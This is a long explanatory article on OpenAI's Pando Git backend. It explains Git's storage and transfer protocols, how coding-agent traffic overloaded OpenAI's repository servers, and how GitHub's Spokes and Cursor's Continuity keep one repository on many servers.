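# Pando, OpenAI's Git-compatible backend for code written by Codex agents

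## What OpenAI built, and how Git stores and moves code

Pando is the server software that stores OpenAI's main code repository and delivers it to the people and programs that work on it. A repository is a set of files and the record of changes to them. OpenAI's is a monorepo, a single repository for the whole company's code. Engineers there read and change it with Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. So does Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an AI system that writes, tests and submits code by itself. OpenAI (2026) described Pando on 2 November in *Scaling Git at OpenAI*, an engineering post by Aaron Friel, Taylor Blau and Ted Nyman. The company built Pando because Codex had multiplied the traffic beyond what the older servers could handle.

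OpenAI replaced only the server side of Git hosting, the backend. *OpenAI Pando* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean walkthrough of OpenAI's post, reports that the company kept Git's network protocol and the Git client, the program on each developer's machine. Engineers and agents still commit, push and fetch as before. The walkthrough also reports that Pando was designed to handle pushes to many branches at once by adding machines, and to let each client download as fast as its own network connection allows. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes Pando as a Rust backend. All development in OpenAI's monorepo now runs on it, and OpenAI reports that the median push takes nearly 80% less time. Anthropic, which had a similar problem, instead replaced Git with its own system, Scion.

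According to OpenNET's *Компания OpenAI представила Pando, высокопроизводительный бэкенд для Git* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI has not published Pando's server code but does not rule out releasing it later. Accounts of Pando's internals therefore rely on what OpenAI has said. The company develops its improvements to the Git client in a public repository, openai/git, and submits them to the Git project. Most of the difficulty comes from the Git behaviour that Pando has to reproduce, which is public and well documented.

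### Objects and refs

A Git repository contains immutable objects and refs, which can be updated. Objects come in four kinds. A blob holds the content of one file, without the file's name. A tree lists the contents of a directory. Each entry has a name, a file mode, and the ID of a blob or another tree (a subdirectory). A commit records one state of the whole project. It contains the ID of a root tree, the IDs of zero or more parent commits that it builds on, an author and a message. A tag object attaches a lasting label to another object, usually a commit that marks a release.

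An object's ID is a hash of its kind and content. A hash function turns any run of bytes into a number of fixed length, and a good one practically never gives two inputs the same number. The online guide *Git Magic* demonstrates this in *Chapter 8. Secrets Revealed*. The reader puts the word "sweet" into a file with any name and adds the file to an empty repository. Git then hashes the word "blob", a space, the length of the content (6 bytes, counting the line break), a zero byte and the content itself, joined in that order. The result begins with aa823728 on every machine, whatever the file's name, so the guide can give the ID in advance. Traditional repositories use the hash function SHA-1, and Git's manual on the pack format also provides for the newer SHA-256.

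This means nobody can edit an object, because different content would have a different ID and so be a different object. It also means a directory that stays the same through a thousand commits is one tree object, which all those commits share.

OpenAI's post illustrates this with a repository of two commits, an example Park reproduces. The root directory contains the file `parser.py` and the directory `docs/`. The second commit changes `parser.py` but not `docs/`.

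| Object | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | blob | first version of `parser.py` |
| B2 | blob | second version of `parser.py` |
| T3 | tree | listing of `docs/` |
| T1 | tree | `parser.py` is B1, `docs/` is T3 |
| T2 | tree | `parser.py` is B2, `docs/` is T3 |
| C1 | commit | root tree T1, no parent |
| C2 | commit | root tree T2, parent C1 |

The edit produces a new blob, B2. The root tree must list B2 instead of B1, so Git creates a new root tree, T2, and a new commit that points to it. Both commits share T3. The second commit therefore adds three objects, however many files `docs/` contains. In a deeper directory structure, changing one file adds one blob, one commit, and one tree for each directory on the path from the root to the file.

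A ref is a name that points to an object, usually a commit. Branches are refs. `refs/heads/main` pointed to C1 until the second commit, and now points to C2. *I taught a bucket to speak git* (Iaso, 2026) lists the files in a new repository after one commit of a single README. There are three object files, for the commit, the tree and the blob, and a file for the branch `main` that contains only the commit's forty-character ID. Moving the branch means replacing that ID.

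Git finds the rest of the history by following links from the refs. `main` points to C2, C2 points to T2 and C1, T2 points to B2 and T3, and so on. In Git, an object is "reachable" if such a path leads to it from a ref. An unreachable object may still be on the disk, but an ordinary clone will not include it.

### Packfiles and deltas

In the simplest case, Git stores each object in its own compressed file, called a loose object, at a path made from the object's ID (`aa/823728…` for the blob above). Loose objects waste space because Git stores two full copies of a long file even if the two versions differ by only one function. Over a repository's lifetime, Git therefore gathers loose objects into packfiles, which can each hold a great many objects, and merges small packfiles into larger ones.

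Within a packfile, Git can store an object as a delta, which describes how to rebuild it from a similar object, called the base. In OpenAI's illustration, the packfile stores the first version of `parser.py` in full and the second only as an instruction to copy the first and add a function, `parse_file()`. According to Git's manual, a delta starts with the sizes of the base and the result, followed by a series of instructions. Each instruction either copies a given range of bytes from the base or inserts the new bytes that come after it. An insert instruction can hold at most 127 bytes, so adding a longer function takes several. The base may itself be a delta, in which case Git has to rebuild the base first.

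Every Git commit leads to whole files, and Git applies deltas afterwards as a form of compression. It is easy to mistake this for a history recorded as a chain of patches, as Iaso admits to having done until working on the storage layer.

Each packfile has a separate index file that lists its object IDs in sorted order, with each object's position in the pack. The index begins with a table of 256 running counts, one for each possible first byte of an ID. To find an ID, Git uses two neighbouring counts to narrow the list to IDs with the same first byte, then runs a binary search on those.

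Each lookup is fast, but any real operation needs many of them. In *Git at any scale*, an essay on the Git storage system of the code-editor company Cursor, Martí points out that the order of objects in a packfile is unrelated to their order in the history. Git also can't plan its reads in advance, because it has to read each object to find the ID of the next. Reading history therefore means jumping around unpredictably in what may be gigabytes of data. A good local disk can handle this, but a network file system can't. Engineers at GitHub, the largest Git host, tried several network file systems before giving up and putting repositories on dedicated file servers.

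### How a fetch works

Git also uses the packfile format to send objects over the network, in both directions. Suppose a developer's copy of the example repository stops at C1, while `main` on the server has moved to C2. The developer runs a fetch to get C2. Git's manual on the pack protocol describes the original form of this exchange.

The server first "advertises" its refs by sending the name of every branch and tag and the ID each one points to. The client compares this list with its own copy and finds that `main` points to C2, a commit it lacks. It replies with a "want" line containing C2's ID. By default, the client may request only IDs that the server advertised.

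Next the client sends "have" lines with the IDs of commits it already has, here just C1. Real histories may contain many thousands of commits, so the standard client sends these lines in batches of 32 while the server acknowledges the ones it also has. Once the acknowledgements cover enough shared history, the client sends "done". The client also ends the search if, after an initial match, it sends 256 more "have" lines without an acknowledgement.

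Now the server can work out what is missing. Write R(x) for the set of objects reachable from commit x. The client needs

R(want) − R(have),

that is, everything reachable from what it requested, minus everything reachable from what it has. R(C2) contains all seven objects in the table, plus whatever lies inside `docs/`. R(C1) contains C1, T1, B1 and T3, plus the same contents of `docs/`. The difference is C2, T2 and B2, and the server puts those three into a packfile and sends it. A first-time clone follows the same course with no "have" lines at all, so nothing drops out and the client receives the full history.

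A client that has C1 must also have B1, so the server can send slightly less data by encoding B2 as a delta against B1 and leaving out B1 itself. A packfile that omits bases its deltas need is called a thin pack. The receiver has to "thicken" it by adding the missing bases before storing it.

The server's response depends on both the "want" and the "have" lines. A colleague whose copy is fifty commits behind needs a different set of objects, so a conventional Git server walks the graph again and builds a separate packfile, though this hardly matters for a small team.

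### How a push works

Now suppose it was the developer who wrote C2 on top of C1, and `main` on the server still points to C1. The push starts like a fetch, with the server advertising its refs. The client can infer from these that the server has C1 and everything reachable from it, so it packs only C2, T2 and B2.

The client then sends a request with three fields: the old value of the ref (C1), the new value (C2) and the ref's name (`refs/heads/main`). An old value of all zeros creates a branch, and a new value of all zeros deletes one. The packfile follows the request. The server unpacks it, checks that `main` still points to C1, runs any acceptance checks its operator has set up, and moves `main` to C2. It then reports the outcome for each ref separately, since one push can update several. In the manual's sample exchange, the client tries to move two branches, and the server accepts the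 change to `debug` but refuses the one to `master`. If the server offers it, the client can request an "atomic" push, which updates either all the refs or none of them.

Martí splits a push into a packfile, which delivers the objects, and a reference transaction, which publishes them. Readers do not see the new commits until the ref moves, because the commits are unreachable before then. A Git host can therefore receive the bulky packfile without coordination, and needs to coordinate only the small ref update, which replaces one ID with another.

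The packfile from this push is not a complete repository. A server that held only this packfile would be missing C1, the parent of C2, and T3, the listing of `docs/` that T2 refers to. It would therefore have neither the earlier history nor a complete copy of the latest files. It might not even be able to reconstruct the new `parser.py`, because if the client sent a thin pack, B2 is stored as changes to B1, which is on the original server.

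Thin packs are normal in a push. According to Git's manual on protocol capabilities, the client assumes that the server can handle them unless the server advertises the "no-thin" option. That option would fix the problem with B2 but not the one with C1 and T3, because the client would still omit every object that it can infer from the advertisement the server has. If the server had also listed a colleague's branch, and the developer had fetched that branch and built on it, the packfile would also have omitted the colleague's commits, and only a reader who already had them could use it.

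### Two rules for a repository on several servers

Git can keep a repository correct with little effort on a single machine. The objects are all on one disk, and to update a ref, Git locks it, checks that its current value matches the old value in the request, and then moves it. A busy repository needs several machines to share the work and survive a crash, and each machine keeps a copy, or replica. Park identifies two conditions in OpenAI's post that the replicas must meet.

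A replica may show a new value for a ref only once it has every object reachable from that value. Suppose a replica receives the update moving `main` to C2 before it receives the packfile. A client would see C2 in the advertisement and request it, but the replica would be unable to send it. Having the packfile from the latest push is not enough either, because that packfile depends on earlier ones, so a replica that missed a push last week may be unable to serve a commit from this morning.

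This condition allows a replica to be late. One that still shows `main` at C1 is out of date, but everything it shows is complete. Martí thinks users mostly cannot accept that delay. The example is a company that tests a change on a hundred machines, three of which cannot find the commit to test. A developer who pushes a commit and then cannot fetch it back has much the same problem.

The other condition is that if two pushes would move the same branch from the same old tip to different new commits, only one may succeed. Suppose a second developer also started from C1 and made a commit C3, whose parent is C1. Both developers now push to `main`, one asking to move it from C1 to C2 and the other from C1 to C3. If the server carried out both in that order, `main` would end at C3, from which C2 is not reachable, and the first developer's work would disappear from the branch without an error message.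 To prevent this, the server checks that the branch still points to the old commit named in the request. When it handles the second request, `main` no longer points to C1, so it rejects the push. The developer whose push was rejected fetches the other developer's commit, combines the two changes and tries again.

When there are several replicas, they must agree on which commit `main` points to next. If each replica checked pushes only against its own copy, one could accept C2 while another accepted C3, and both comparisons would be correct. The replicas do not need to coordinate updates to `main` with updates to an unrelated branch, because pushes to different branches cannot overwrite each other. Under the two conditions, a push to one branch has to wait for a push to another only if it builds on commits that the other push delivers.

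## How coding agents overloaded OpenAI's repository

From late 2025, the servers behind OpenAI's monorepo could not keep up with their traffic. Fetches and pushes slowed, merges failed, and reliability dropped below 90% for a time, according to Park's walkthrough, *OpenAI Pando*. The number of commits had been rising for longer, and OpenAI reports more than 14 times as many in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2024. Steady growth over those ten quarters would be about 30% a quarter, or a doubling every eight months. The growth was probably uneven, because OpenAI's engineers date the "staggering" rise in demand to the past year.

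The old backend was probably GitHub, or something closely tied to it. 听雨 (2026), in *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞*, a Chinese news article, recalls a March 2026 report in The Information, a technology news site, that GitHub outages had repeatedly hit OpenAI's engineers and that the company was building a replacement. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, still called the repository OpenAI's "internal GitHub monorepo" in September, months after Pando had begun to carry traffic. GitHub was struggling over the same period. In October 2025 it planned for ten times its capacity, and it later raised the target to thirty times. The essay *Ninety Million Pull Requests* attributes this to agent traffic, which had accelerated sharply since mid-December. The timing is consistent with GitHub being the old backend, though agents could have overloaded GitHub and a separate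 OpenAI system at the same time.

Park doesn't say what the 90% figure measures. It is most likely the share of merges that succeeded, because Park mentions it directly after the failed merges, and OpenAI says merge reliability improved under Pando. On that reading, more than one merge in ten failed at the worst point. If the figure means uptime, the service was down for more than 2.4 hours a day. If it means the success rate of every Git operation, CI (the automatic jobs that build and test each change) would have nearly stopped. With 20 jobs per push and one fetch in ten failing, all 20 jobs would get their code only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) unless they retried.

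### How one engineer's work multiplies

According to 听雨's summary of OpenAI's explanation, an engineer used to carry one change forward at a time, but with Codex can have several ready at once. Emma Tang, who heads a data platform team at OpenAI, told the online publication Every in July 2026 that engineers now watch about ten Codex threads each. Every task that changes code needs a branch, and each round of corrections needs another push. Each push starts several CI jobs, which typically run on separate machines, so each job must first fetch the same commit.

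The following numbers are invented, but they show how the multiplication works.

| | One open change per engineer | Five open changes per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 100 | 100 |
| Open changes | 100 | 500 |
| Pushes a day, at 4 per change | 400 | 2,000 |
| CI fetches a day, at 20 jobs per push | 8,000 | 40,000 |

The company's servers have five times the work even though it has hired nobody. If agents pushed twice as often and the company also doubled its CI jobs per push, pushes would double to 4,000 and fetches would quadruple to 160,000. The 20 fetches for a push arrive almost together, so the traffic comes in bursts that don't show up in daily totals. Developers' machines and research jobs add more fetches and clones.

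Real ratios can be much higher. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quotes figures showing that Anthropic's CI copies code out of its repository about 25 million times a day, compared with about 30,000 merges, or roughly 800 copies per merge.

The number of people submitting code at OpenAI has also grown. The publication Every found product managers, data scientists and sales staff using Codex to write and submit code for internal systems. Tang's team received five to ten times as many pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) as a year earlier.

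### Three bottlenecks

More traffic can exhaust a Git server in several ways, and adding machines does not relieve all of them.

One is contention between writes, where a push has to wait for another or loses to it. Some of this is unavoidable on trunk, the main branch, because only one of two competing pushes can succeed. According to *Dimensions of scale in Git*, a chapter of the online guide Monorepo Book, a developer whose push fails may fail again, since someone else can push while they are combining the two changes. Pushes can compete even if they change different files or belong to different projects.

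This gets worse quickly as merges become more frequent. Suppose that each open change in the example merges once a day, at a random moment in an eight-hour working day. Each attempt takes six seconds from reading trunk's tip to moving it, and succeeds if nobody else merges during that time. The probability of success is then

e^(−6/t),

where t is the average gap between merges in seconds. With 100 merges a day, the gap is 288 seconds and about 2% of attempts fail. With 500 merges, it is 58 seconds and about 10% fail. If an overloaded server stretches the six seconds to thirty, 41% fail, and every failure brings another fetch and another push. Slow operations and failed merges may have fed each other in this way at OpenAI, although a host can avoid the race by putting merges in a queue.

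Pushes to unrelated branches may also have to wait for each other if a system puts all writes to a repository in a single order. *OpenAI Pando* identifies this as the problem OpenAI saw in existing designs. Write contention is older than coding agents. In a post about large monorepos, GitHub (2021) reported failed pushes among its customers and in its own monorepo. It helped customers combine several pushes into one, which reduced the number of write transactions that took a lock, but still saw unusually many failures. The telltale sign of contention is that pushes wait or fail while the processors and network have spare capacity.

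When clients fetch, the server builds a separate packfile for each one, which OpenNET describes as a load on both processor and disk. Even CI jobs fetching the same commit may each need their own packfile if they already have different parts of the history. When processors are the limit, a client waits a long time for the first byte, and then the download runs at normal speed.

Engineers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had this problem in their own CI. An ordinary download cache could not solve it, because the most demanding part of a fetch was computation specific to each request. Cloning from GitHub on demand would have moved the load to GitHub's servers, which limit how many requests they accept. Adding copies of the repository did not help either, because every copy has to take in every push. In the invented example, going from five copies to ten would reduce the fetches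 each copy handles from 8,000 to 4,000, but the 2,000 pushes would require 20,000 writes instead of 10,000, before counting the work of keeping the copies in agreement. Datadog's engineers found that adding a server increased this overhead.

Network bandwidth is the remaining limit, and the amount needed depends mostly on how much of the repository each client already has. If the 40,000 fetches average 20 megabytes, they add up to 800 gigabytes a day, which a single ordinary server could send. If every job instead starts with an empty disk and clones 10 gigabytes, the total is 400 terabytes a day, an average of 37 gigabits per second. In that case, downloads start promptly but run slowly, and large ones are delayed most. OpenNET reports that Pando now carries about a petabyte a day, an average of 93 gigabits per second.

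Automated systems can cause this kind of load without AI. *GitFarm* (Dwivedi, Hacholli and Bettigole, 2026) reports that clones and repeated fetches at Uber used substantial computing and disk capacity across hundreds of automated systems. Caches in the CI software shortened the clones, but they needed manual upkeep, and jobs on fresh machines still took several minutes to start.

OpenAI's symptoms fit more than one bottleneck. Slow pushes and failed merges suggest contention, and slow fetches suggest a shortage of processors or bandwidth. But if one machine does everything and packfile builds occupy all its processors, a push has to wait even when no other push is in its way. Some failed merges may also have had nothing to do with load. *Ninety Million Pull Requests* recounts that on 23 April 2026 a defect in GitHub's merge queue produced incorrect merges that silently undid earlier changes.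 Still, merges at OpenAI became more reliable after the company replaced its Git backend, so the old backend probably caused at least some of the trouble.

### Git, or the way of serving it

OpenAI concluded that the problem was the way it served its monorepo, not a limit of Git itself, according to *OpenAI Pando*. The company kept Git, partly so that people outside OpenAI could use its improvements to the Git client.

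The bottlenecks mostly support that decision. A server that puts pushes to unrelated branches in a single order creates a queue that Git's rules don't require. Similarly, a client must end up with every object it lacks, but the server doesn't have to compute a new packfile each time to make that happen.

Two of the problems do come from Git. Every ordinary clone downloads the full history, so each new clone downloads more as the repository grows. Developers who push directly to trunk will also race each other however fast the servers are, which is why Monorepo Book calls this a bottleneck at the level of Git. A faster backend shortens each attempt, which helps a lot in the example above, but trunk can still point to only one commit at a time. Anthropic had similar growth and chose to replace Git, so the symptoms alone did not determine whether to keep Git.

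### What 14 times the commits means

The commit curve is a better measure of server load than of how much faster AI makes software development, because a server has to store an agent's commit whether or not anyone ends up using it. It measures load only approximately, since ten commits in one push need only one branch update, while ten separate pushes need ten, and each may start its own CI jobs.

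The commit count has to be adjusted for staff growth before it can measure output. Every reported that more than 5,000 OpenAI employees used one internal data tool, so the company had at least that many people in mid-2026. If the staff had quadrupled since early 2024, a figure used here only for illustration, 14 times the commits would be 3.5 times the commits per employee. Even that comparison is imperfect, because many employees who submit code now would not have done so in 2024.

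Commit counts also depend on the size of each commit. An agent that saves its work after every step may produce ten commits where a person would have made two. If the average commit had shrunk by half, adjusting for size would reduce the 3.5 to 1.75. But an agent can also put a thousand lines into one commit, so the 3.5 could instead be too low. Pull requests are a somewhat better unit, since splitting a change into more commits doesn't add to their number. The five- to tenfold rise in pull requests on Tang's team is therefore evidence of more proposed changes, but it comes from one team whose systems much of the company depends on.

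GitHub's totals show that commits can be a loose measure of output. Nesbitt gives 1.4 billion commits a month in April 2026 and 2.9 billion in August. Smith (2026) reports 7.38 billion for September in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*. The jump from August to September probably came from many more agents running, or from agents committing more often, rather than from programmers and agents producing two and a half times as much useful software. Smith also cautions that faster commits do not mean faster delivery, because tests and reviews still have to keep up.

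Agents also produce work that nobody keeps. Researchers at Drexel University and Missouri University of Science and Technology studied more than 33,000 pull requests that agents wrote on GitHub, according to LeadDev, a publication for software engineering leaders. Projects merged 82.6% of those from Codex, though the rate varied widely between agents. If the same rate held at OpenAI, discarded pull requests would add only modestly to the number merged. But the study counted only work that reached a pull request, so it missed attempts discarded earlier. For example, an engineer who has three agents try the same fix and submits the best attempt discards the other two.

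METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found a much lower rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge agents' solutions to a standard set of programming tasks. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, so passing tests doesn't mean that code is worth merging. The result is a poor estimate for Codex in 2026 because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike in normal use, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

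Direct estimates of output are scarcer. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building an internal product in which Codex wrote every line. The team estimated that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. This estimate is more relevant than a commit count because it concerns finished software, but the team had no hand-written version to compare against. The product was also new, and changes to an old, crowded monorepo may go more slowly.

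Navigara's *OpenAI — Engineering Performance* estimates output per engineer using the vendor's own score, apparently from public repositories. OpenAI's score rose from 18% below an index of 500 open-source projects to 141% above it, roughly tripling relative to the index. The score covers little of the work inside the monorepo, and a different way of valuing code could give a different result.

These figures make it likely that output per person rose, but they don't support a 14-fold increase. Some of the additional commits may be repairs. Tang told Every that internal reliability problems had grown with the pace of change, and that people who shipped broken code often could not help fix it because they didn't fully understand it.

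## Two established ways to run one repository on many servers

Before designing Pando, OpenAI modelled and compared the two usual ways of running one Git repository on several servers, according to *OpenAI Pando*. In three-phase commit, the servers agree on each push in three rounds of messages before it takes effect. With a write-ahead log, a server first saves each push to an ordered record, and the other servers replay the pushes from that record.

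In its early years GitHub kept each repository on one machine, with spare file servers that sat mostly idle. Adding machines let it store more repositories but didn't let any one repository handle more traffic. In 2016 it began keeping three live copies of each repository. A push had to reach all three, but any one of them could answer a fetch, and GitHub's *Introducing DGit* (2016) reports that each repository could handle nearly three times as much traffic. According to GitHub's *Stretching Spokes* (2017), reads outnumber writes by about 100 to 1. Each copy does a third of the reads and all of the writes, so if a read and a write take the same amount of work, three copies can handle 2.94 times as much traffic as one.

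### Storing each Git object separately

Martí explains why storing Git objects in a distributed hash table often fails at scale. A distributed hash table is a database spread over many machines in which programs look up each value by its key. Git objects seem to suit this design because the object's ID could be the key and its content the value, and the database would take care of copies and crashes. But Git has to read each object to find the next, so every step through the history requires a separate trip over the network. If a lookup takes one millisecond, walking back through 100,000 commits takes 100 seconds, however many machines the database has. The client also expects a packfile, so the server has to pack the objects again after collecting them.

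Martí considers an experiment by Shawn Pearce at Google the most promising attempt. *Store Git on any DHT* (Pearce, 2011) added a database storage layer to JGit, a version of Git written in Java, and connected it to several databases, including Google's Bigtable. Four months later, Pearce was close to giving up. Cloning the Linux kernel repository, which then held about two million objects and 400 megabytes of packed data, took 15 to 30 minutes.

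*Update on JGit on DHT* (Pearce, 2011) calculates how much index data the server had to load for that clone. An ordinary pack index uses 28 bytes to record where each object is, but the database used at least 117, mostly for long keys. The database's records came to 223 MiB for the whole kernel (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). Smaller indexes and other data stored alongside the objects brought the total to 248 MiB, compared with 55 MiB for the pack index.

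Pearce had already grouped the objects into chunks of about 1 MiB, a detail missing from Martí's short account. A chunk of commits and directory listings held 2,600 objects on average, which saved many round trips. But each chunk's key was a hash of its content, so the server could not tell which chunk it would need next unless each chunk also listed the chunks that followed.

The extra 193 MiB can't explain the delay by itself, since gigabit Ethernet carries that much in under two seconds. The two million index lookups probably added more delay, because the server had to batch them, send them and match the replies to the objects. In a first message to the same thread, Pearce also suspected "some pretty poor design decisions" in the database layout. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against looking up every object in a remote index, but weaker evidence against database designs in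 general.

Pearce's replacement stored whole packfiles and their ordinary indexes behind an interface like Amazon S3's, a cloud storage service. In a simulation where reading each 1 MB block took half a second to two seconds, it could still clone the Linux kernel in minutes with about a gigabyte of memory for caching. It also needed little more than a third as much code as the database version. By September 2012 Google had been running the replacement for months, and *Delete storage.dht package* (Pearce, 2012) removed the database version from JGit.

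### Three-phase commit in GitHub's Spokes

GitHub's system of live copies, now called Spokes, also stores whole packfiles. Each replica is an ordinary Git repository on a fast local disk. Martí says most Git hosts now use some variant of this approach. At first GitHub kept at least three replicas of each repository, and by 2021 it kept five by default across three data centres, according to a passage that Willison (2021) quotes.

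Suppose a repository has five replicas and a developer pushes C2, to move `main` on from C1.

1. **Packfile.** A proxy passes the packfile to all five replicas at once, which needs no coordination.
2. **Lock.** The coordinator, the program in charge of the push, locks the repository on a majority of the replicas.
3. **Vote.** The coordinator sends the replicas the proposed change. Each one locks `main`, checks that it still points to C1, and replies whether it can make the change.
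4. **Pre-commit.** If enough replicas can, the coordinator notifies them that the vote has passed, and they acknowledge this. `main` still points to C1.
5. **Commit.** On the coordinator's instruction, the replicas move `main` to C2 and release their locks. The developer's client then receives confirmation.

The pre-commit round protects against a coordinator crash. Without it, a replica that had voted yes and then lost contact could not determine whether the others had already moved `main`, and would have to keep its lock. In the textbook protocol, no replica commits until all of them have acknowledged the result of the vote. If any surviving replica has received notice that the vote passed, the survivors can finish the push. If none has, no replica can have moved `main`, and the survivors can safely cancel the push.

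The repository lock puts pushes in order. Any two majorities of the same five replicas share at least one replica, so two pushes can't hold the lock at the same time. A competing push from C1 to C3 has to wait and then fails its check. A push to an unrelated branch also has to wait, even though it conflicts with nothing. GitHub's *Building resilience in Spokes* (2016) describes this as "eliminating concurrent writes entirely".

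After every update, GitHub compares a checksum of all the refs to make sure that the replicas still match. It combines one hash per ref with the operation exclusive-or (XOR), which cancels itself out when applied twice. The checksum after the push is therefore

new = old XOR hash(`main`, C1) XOR hash(`main`, C2).

The update takes two hashes, whether the repository has ten refs or a million.

Spokes replicas are normally all up to date by the time a push succeeds, so the developer can fetch C2 back immediately, and CI jobs can fetch it from the nearest replica without waiting for that replica to catch up. Losing one server doesn't lose any code, because Spokes rejects any push it can't store on at least two servers.

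Pushes are slower as a result. A round trip across the continental United States takes 60 to 80 milliseconds, and GitHub counted four round trips for each update, or 240 to 320 milliseconds. That fits GitHub's overall figure of about a third of a second per update, which limits a repository to roughly three updates a second.

A push needs only a majority of replicas to accept it, so a broken server doesn't block it. The coordinator normally waits for every replica, though, so a slow server still delays the push. In 2016, only a few dozen of GitHub's many millions of daily writes ended in a split vote, usually because a busy replica had timed out. Spokes took that replica out of service and repaired it, mostly within a minute or two.

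Each additional replica makes such a delay more likely. Suppose that every replica is slow to answer 1% of requests, at random, and that a push takes four round trips. With n replicas, the share of pushes that meet at least one slow answer is

1 − 0.99^(4n).

This comes to 11% with three replicas, 18% with five and 98% with a hundred. In the version of Spokes that customers run on their own servers, GitHub lets distant replicas serve reads without a vote. These replicas don't hold up pushes, but they can fall behind.

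GitHub itself uses some of the three updates a second. Whenever someone pushes to a project's main branch, GitHub computes a test merge and a test rebase for every open pull request that targets it, and stores the results under refs. In some repositories this meant more than a hundred updates, which could keep the repository busy for 30 seconds. GitHub then combined some of these updates and gave users' pushes priority.

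Coding agents make this problem much bigger. The invented company with 500 open changes and 500 merges a day would need 1,000 bookkeeping updates per merge, or 500,000 a day. These would take 46 hours if done one at a time at GitHub's 2017 speed. GitHub has since made pushes much faster, and in 2021 it reported that it could handle at least ten times as much push traffic.

Agents also create many small repositories that hardly anyone opens again. Spokes still has to keep three copies of each, because those copies are the only authoritative record. Martí writes that, for the same reason, the host needs a database of every copy's location and expected checksum, and has to repair damage quickly. If two of the three copies are corrupt, nobody can push. Martí works for a competitor, but GitHub's own descriptions support most of this criticism.

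### A write-ahead log in Cursor's Continuity

Continuity, which Cursor described in August 2026 and uses for its hosting product Origin, keeps the authoritative record in a log outside the Git servers. The log is in cloud object storage (Cursor uses Amazon S3), a kind of service that stores large files under simple names. These files are also called "objects", but they are unrelated to Git objects. The repositories on the servers' disks are only a cache, which Continuity can delete and rebuild from the log.

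The same push of C2 now goes through one server, the primary.

1. The primary writes the packfile to its own disk and uploads it to S3 as a log entry at the same time.
2. It locks `main` in its own copy of the repository and checks that the branch still points to C1.
3. It adds a pointer to the new entry in the log's index, a single file in S3. The push counts from this moment.
4. It moves `main` to C2 in its own copy and confirms the push to the developer.

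If the primary crashes before it updates the index, the push has not taken effect and the developer can repeat it. If it crashes afterwards, the push survives even if the primary's disk is lost, because S3 has both the packfile and the index.

The primary updates the index by compare-and-swap, which means S3 accepts the new version only if the index hasn't changed since the primary last read it. Git's own check for a push is similar but covers only the branch being pushed, whereas the index covers the whole repository. So if another server has just added a push to an unrelated branch, the update fails and the primary has to catch up and try again, even though the two pushes don't conflict.

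To make such collisions rare, Continuity normally sends all pushes for a repository to the same server. A formula determines that server from the repository's ID and the list of healthy servers, so Cursor doesn't need a database recording which server handles each repository. After a failure, two servers may briefly act as primary at once, but the compare-and-swap still prevents them from overwriting each other's pushes.

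Replicas receive short network messages about new pushes, but some of these get lost, so a replica checks with S3 that its index is current before serving a fetch. If it is, the check takes less than 10 milliseconds on average. Otherwise, S3 returns the new index, and the replica downloads the missing entries before answering the client. Clients therefore always see the latest state, as with Spokes, but each read depends on S3.

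In return, a push no longer has to wait for the replicas. Martí reports that in stress tests with up to 100 replicas, read capacity grew in proportion to their number and pushes did not slow down. An idle repository needs no copy on any server's disk. In Continuity, only the primary does compaction, the processor-heavy work of merging many small packfiles into fewer large ones, and the replicas download the result. In Spokes, every replica has to do this work itself. Because the log records every push, engineers can also trace a fault back to the moment it occurred and undo it.

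*BtrLog* (Kuschewski, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes cloud object storage as impractical for the logs of databases that process many small transactions, because each write is slow and costs money. This matters less for a Git server, which has far fewer writes to record. Continuity can sustain up to 120 pushes a second on standard S3 and more than 300 on a faster variant, S3 Express One Zone. The faster variant keeps its data in one availability zone (a separate site or group of sites) instead of three, and *BtrLog* rates its availability lower.

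*Scaling Git*, a design proposal from another large Git host, GitLab, similarly separates lasting storage from replaceable servers. The design would handle more requests, but slightly more slowly.

### The limit that both designs share

Spokes and Continuity both put all pushes to a repository in one order, whichever branches they go to. If each push blocks the others for T seconds, the repository can accept at most 1/T pushes a second. If T is 50 milliseconds, the limit is 20 pushes a second. If 1,000 agents push at the same moment, each to its own branch, the last push finishes after 50 seconds, even though Git's rules would allow all 1,000 to run at the same time.

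Pushes slow down well before traffic reaches the ceiling. If they arrive at random and the line is busy for a share ρ of the time, queueing theory gives an average wait of

ρT / (2(1 − ρ))

before a push gets its turn. With T at 50 milliseconds, the waits are as follows.

| Pushes per second | Line busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25 ms |
| 16 | 80% | 100 ms |
| 19 | 95% | 475 ms |
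| 19.8 | 99% | about 2.5 s |

Most companies are far below this. The hypothetical company with 100 engineers makes 2,000 pushes in an eight-hour day, or one every 14 seconds. With 5,000 engineers pushing at the same rate, it would make 3.5 a second. A system with a limit of 20 a second could handle that comfortably, but Spokes at its 2017 speed would fall behind even without the bookkeeping.

The usual way to raise this limit is batching, which puts several pushes in one write to the log. If each write takes 50 milliseconds, putting ten pushes in each raises the limit from 20 pushes a second to 200. Continuity batches pushes because one S3 write per push would be too slow for a busy repository. If its writes took 50 milliseconds, it would need to put six pushes in each to handle 120 pushes a second.

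Batching delays some pushes, because a push that arrives while a write is under way has to wait for the next write. When writes follow each other without a break, this wait averages 25 milliseconds, on top of the 50 that the push's own write takes. If a batch's compare-and-swap fails, every push in the batch has to wait for another attempt.

Combining different developers' pushes into one transaction is also difficult with three-phase commit, because Git applies a ref transaction completely or not at all. One outdated push would cancel all the others in the transaction unless the host removed it first. GitHub's bookkeeping updates are easier to combine because they all come from GitHub and can be delayed.

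Batching also leaves all the writing to one machine. Continuity's primary has to receive every packfile, check every ref update and compact the results. In Cursor's fastest setup, compaction limits pushes to slightly more than 300 a second. Adding replicas doesn't raise that limit, because they only help with reads. Still, 300 pushes a second is more than 80 times what the invented company with 5,000 engineers needs on average, so a well-batched log would be enough for almost any company today. The case for giving up the single order is stronger where pushes come in large bursts, or where a short wait on every push matters.

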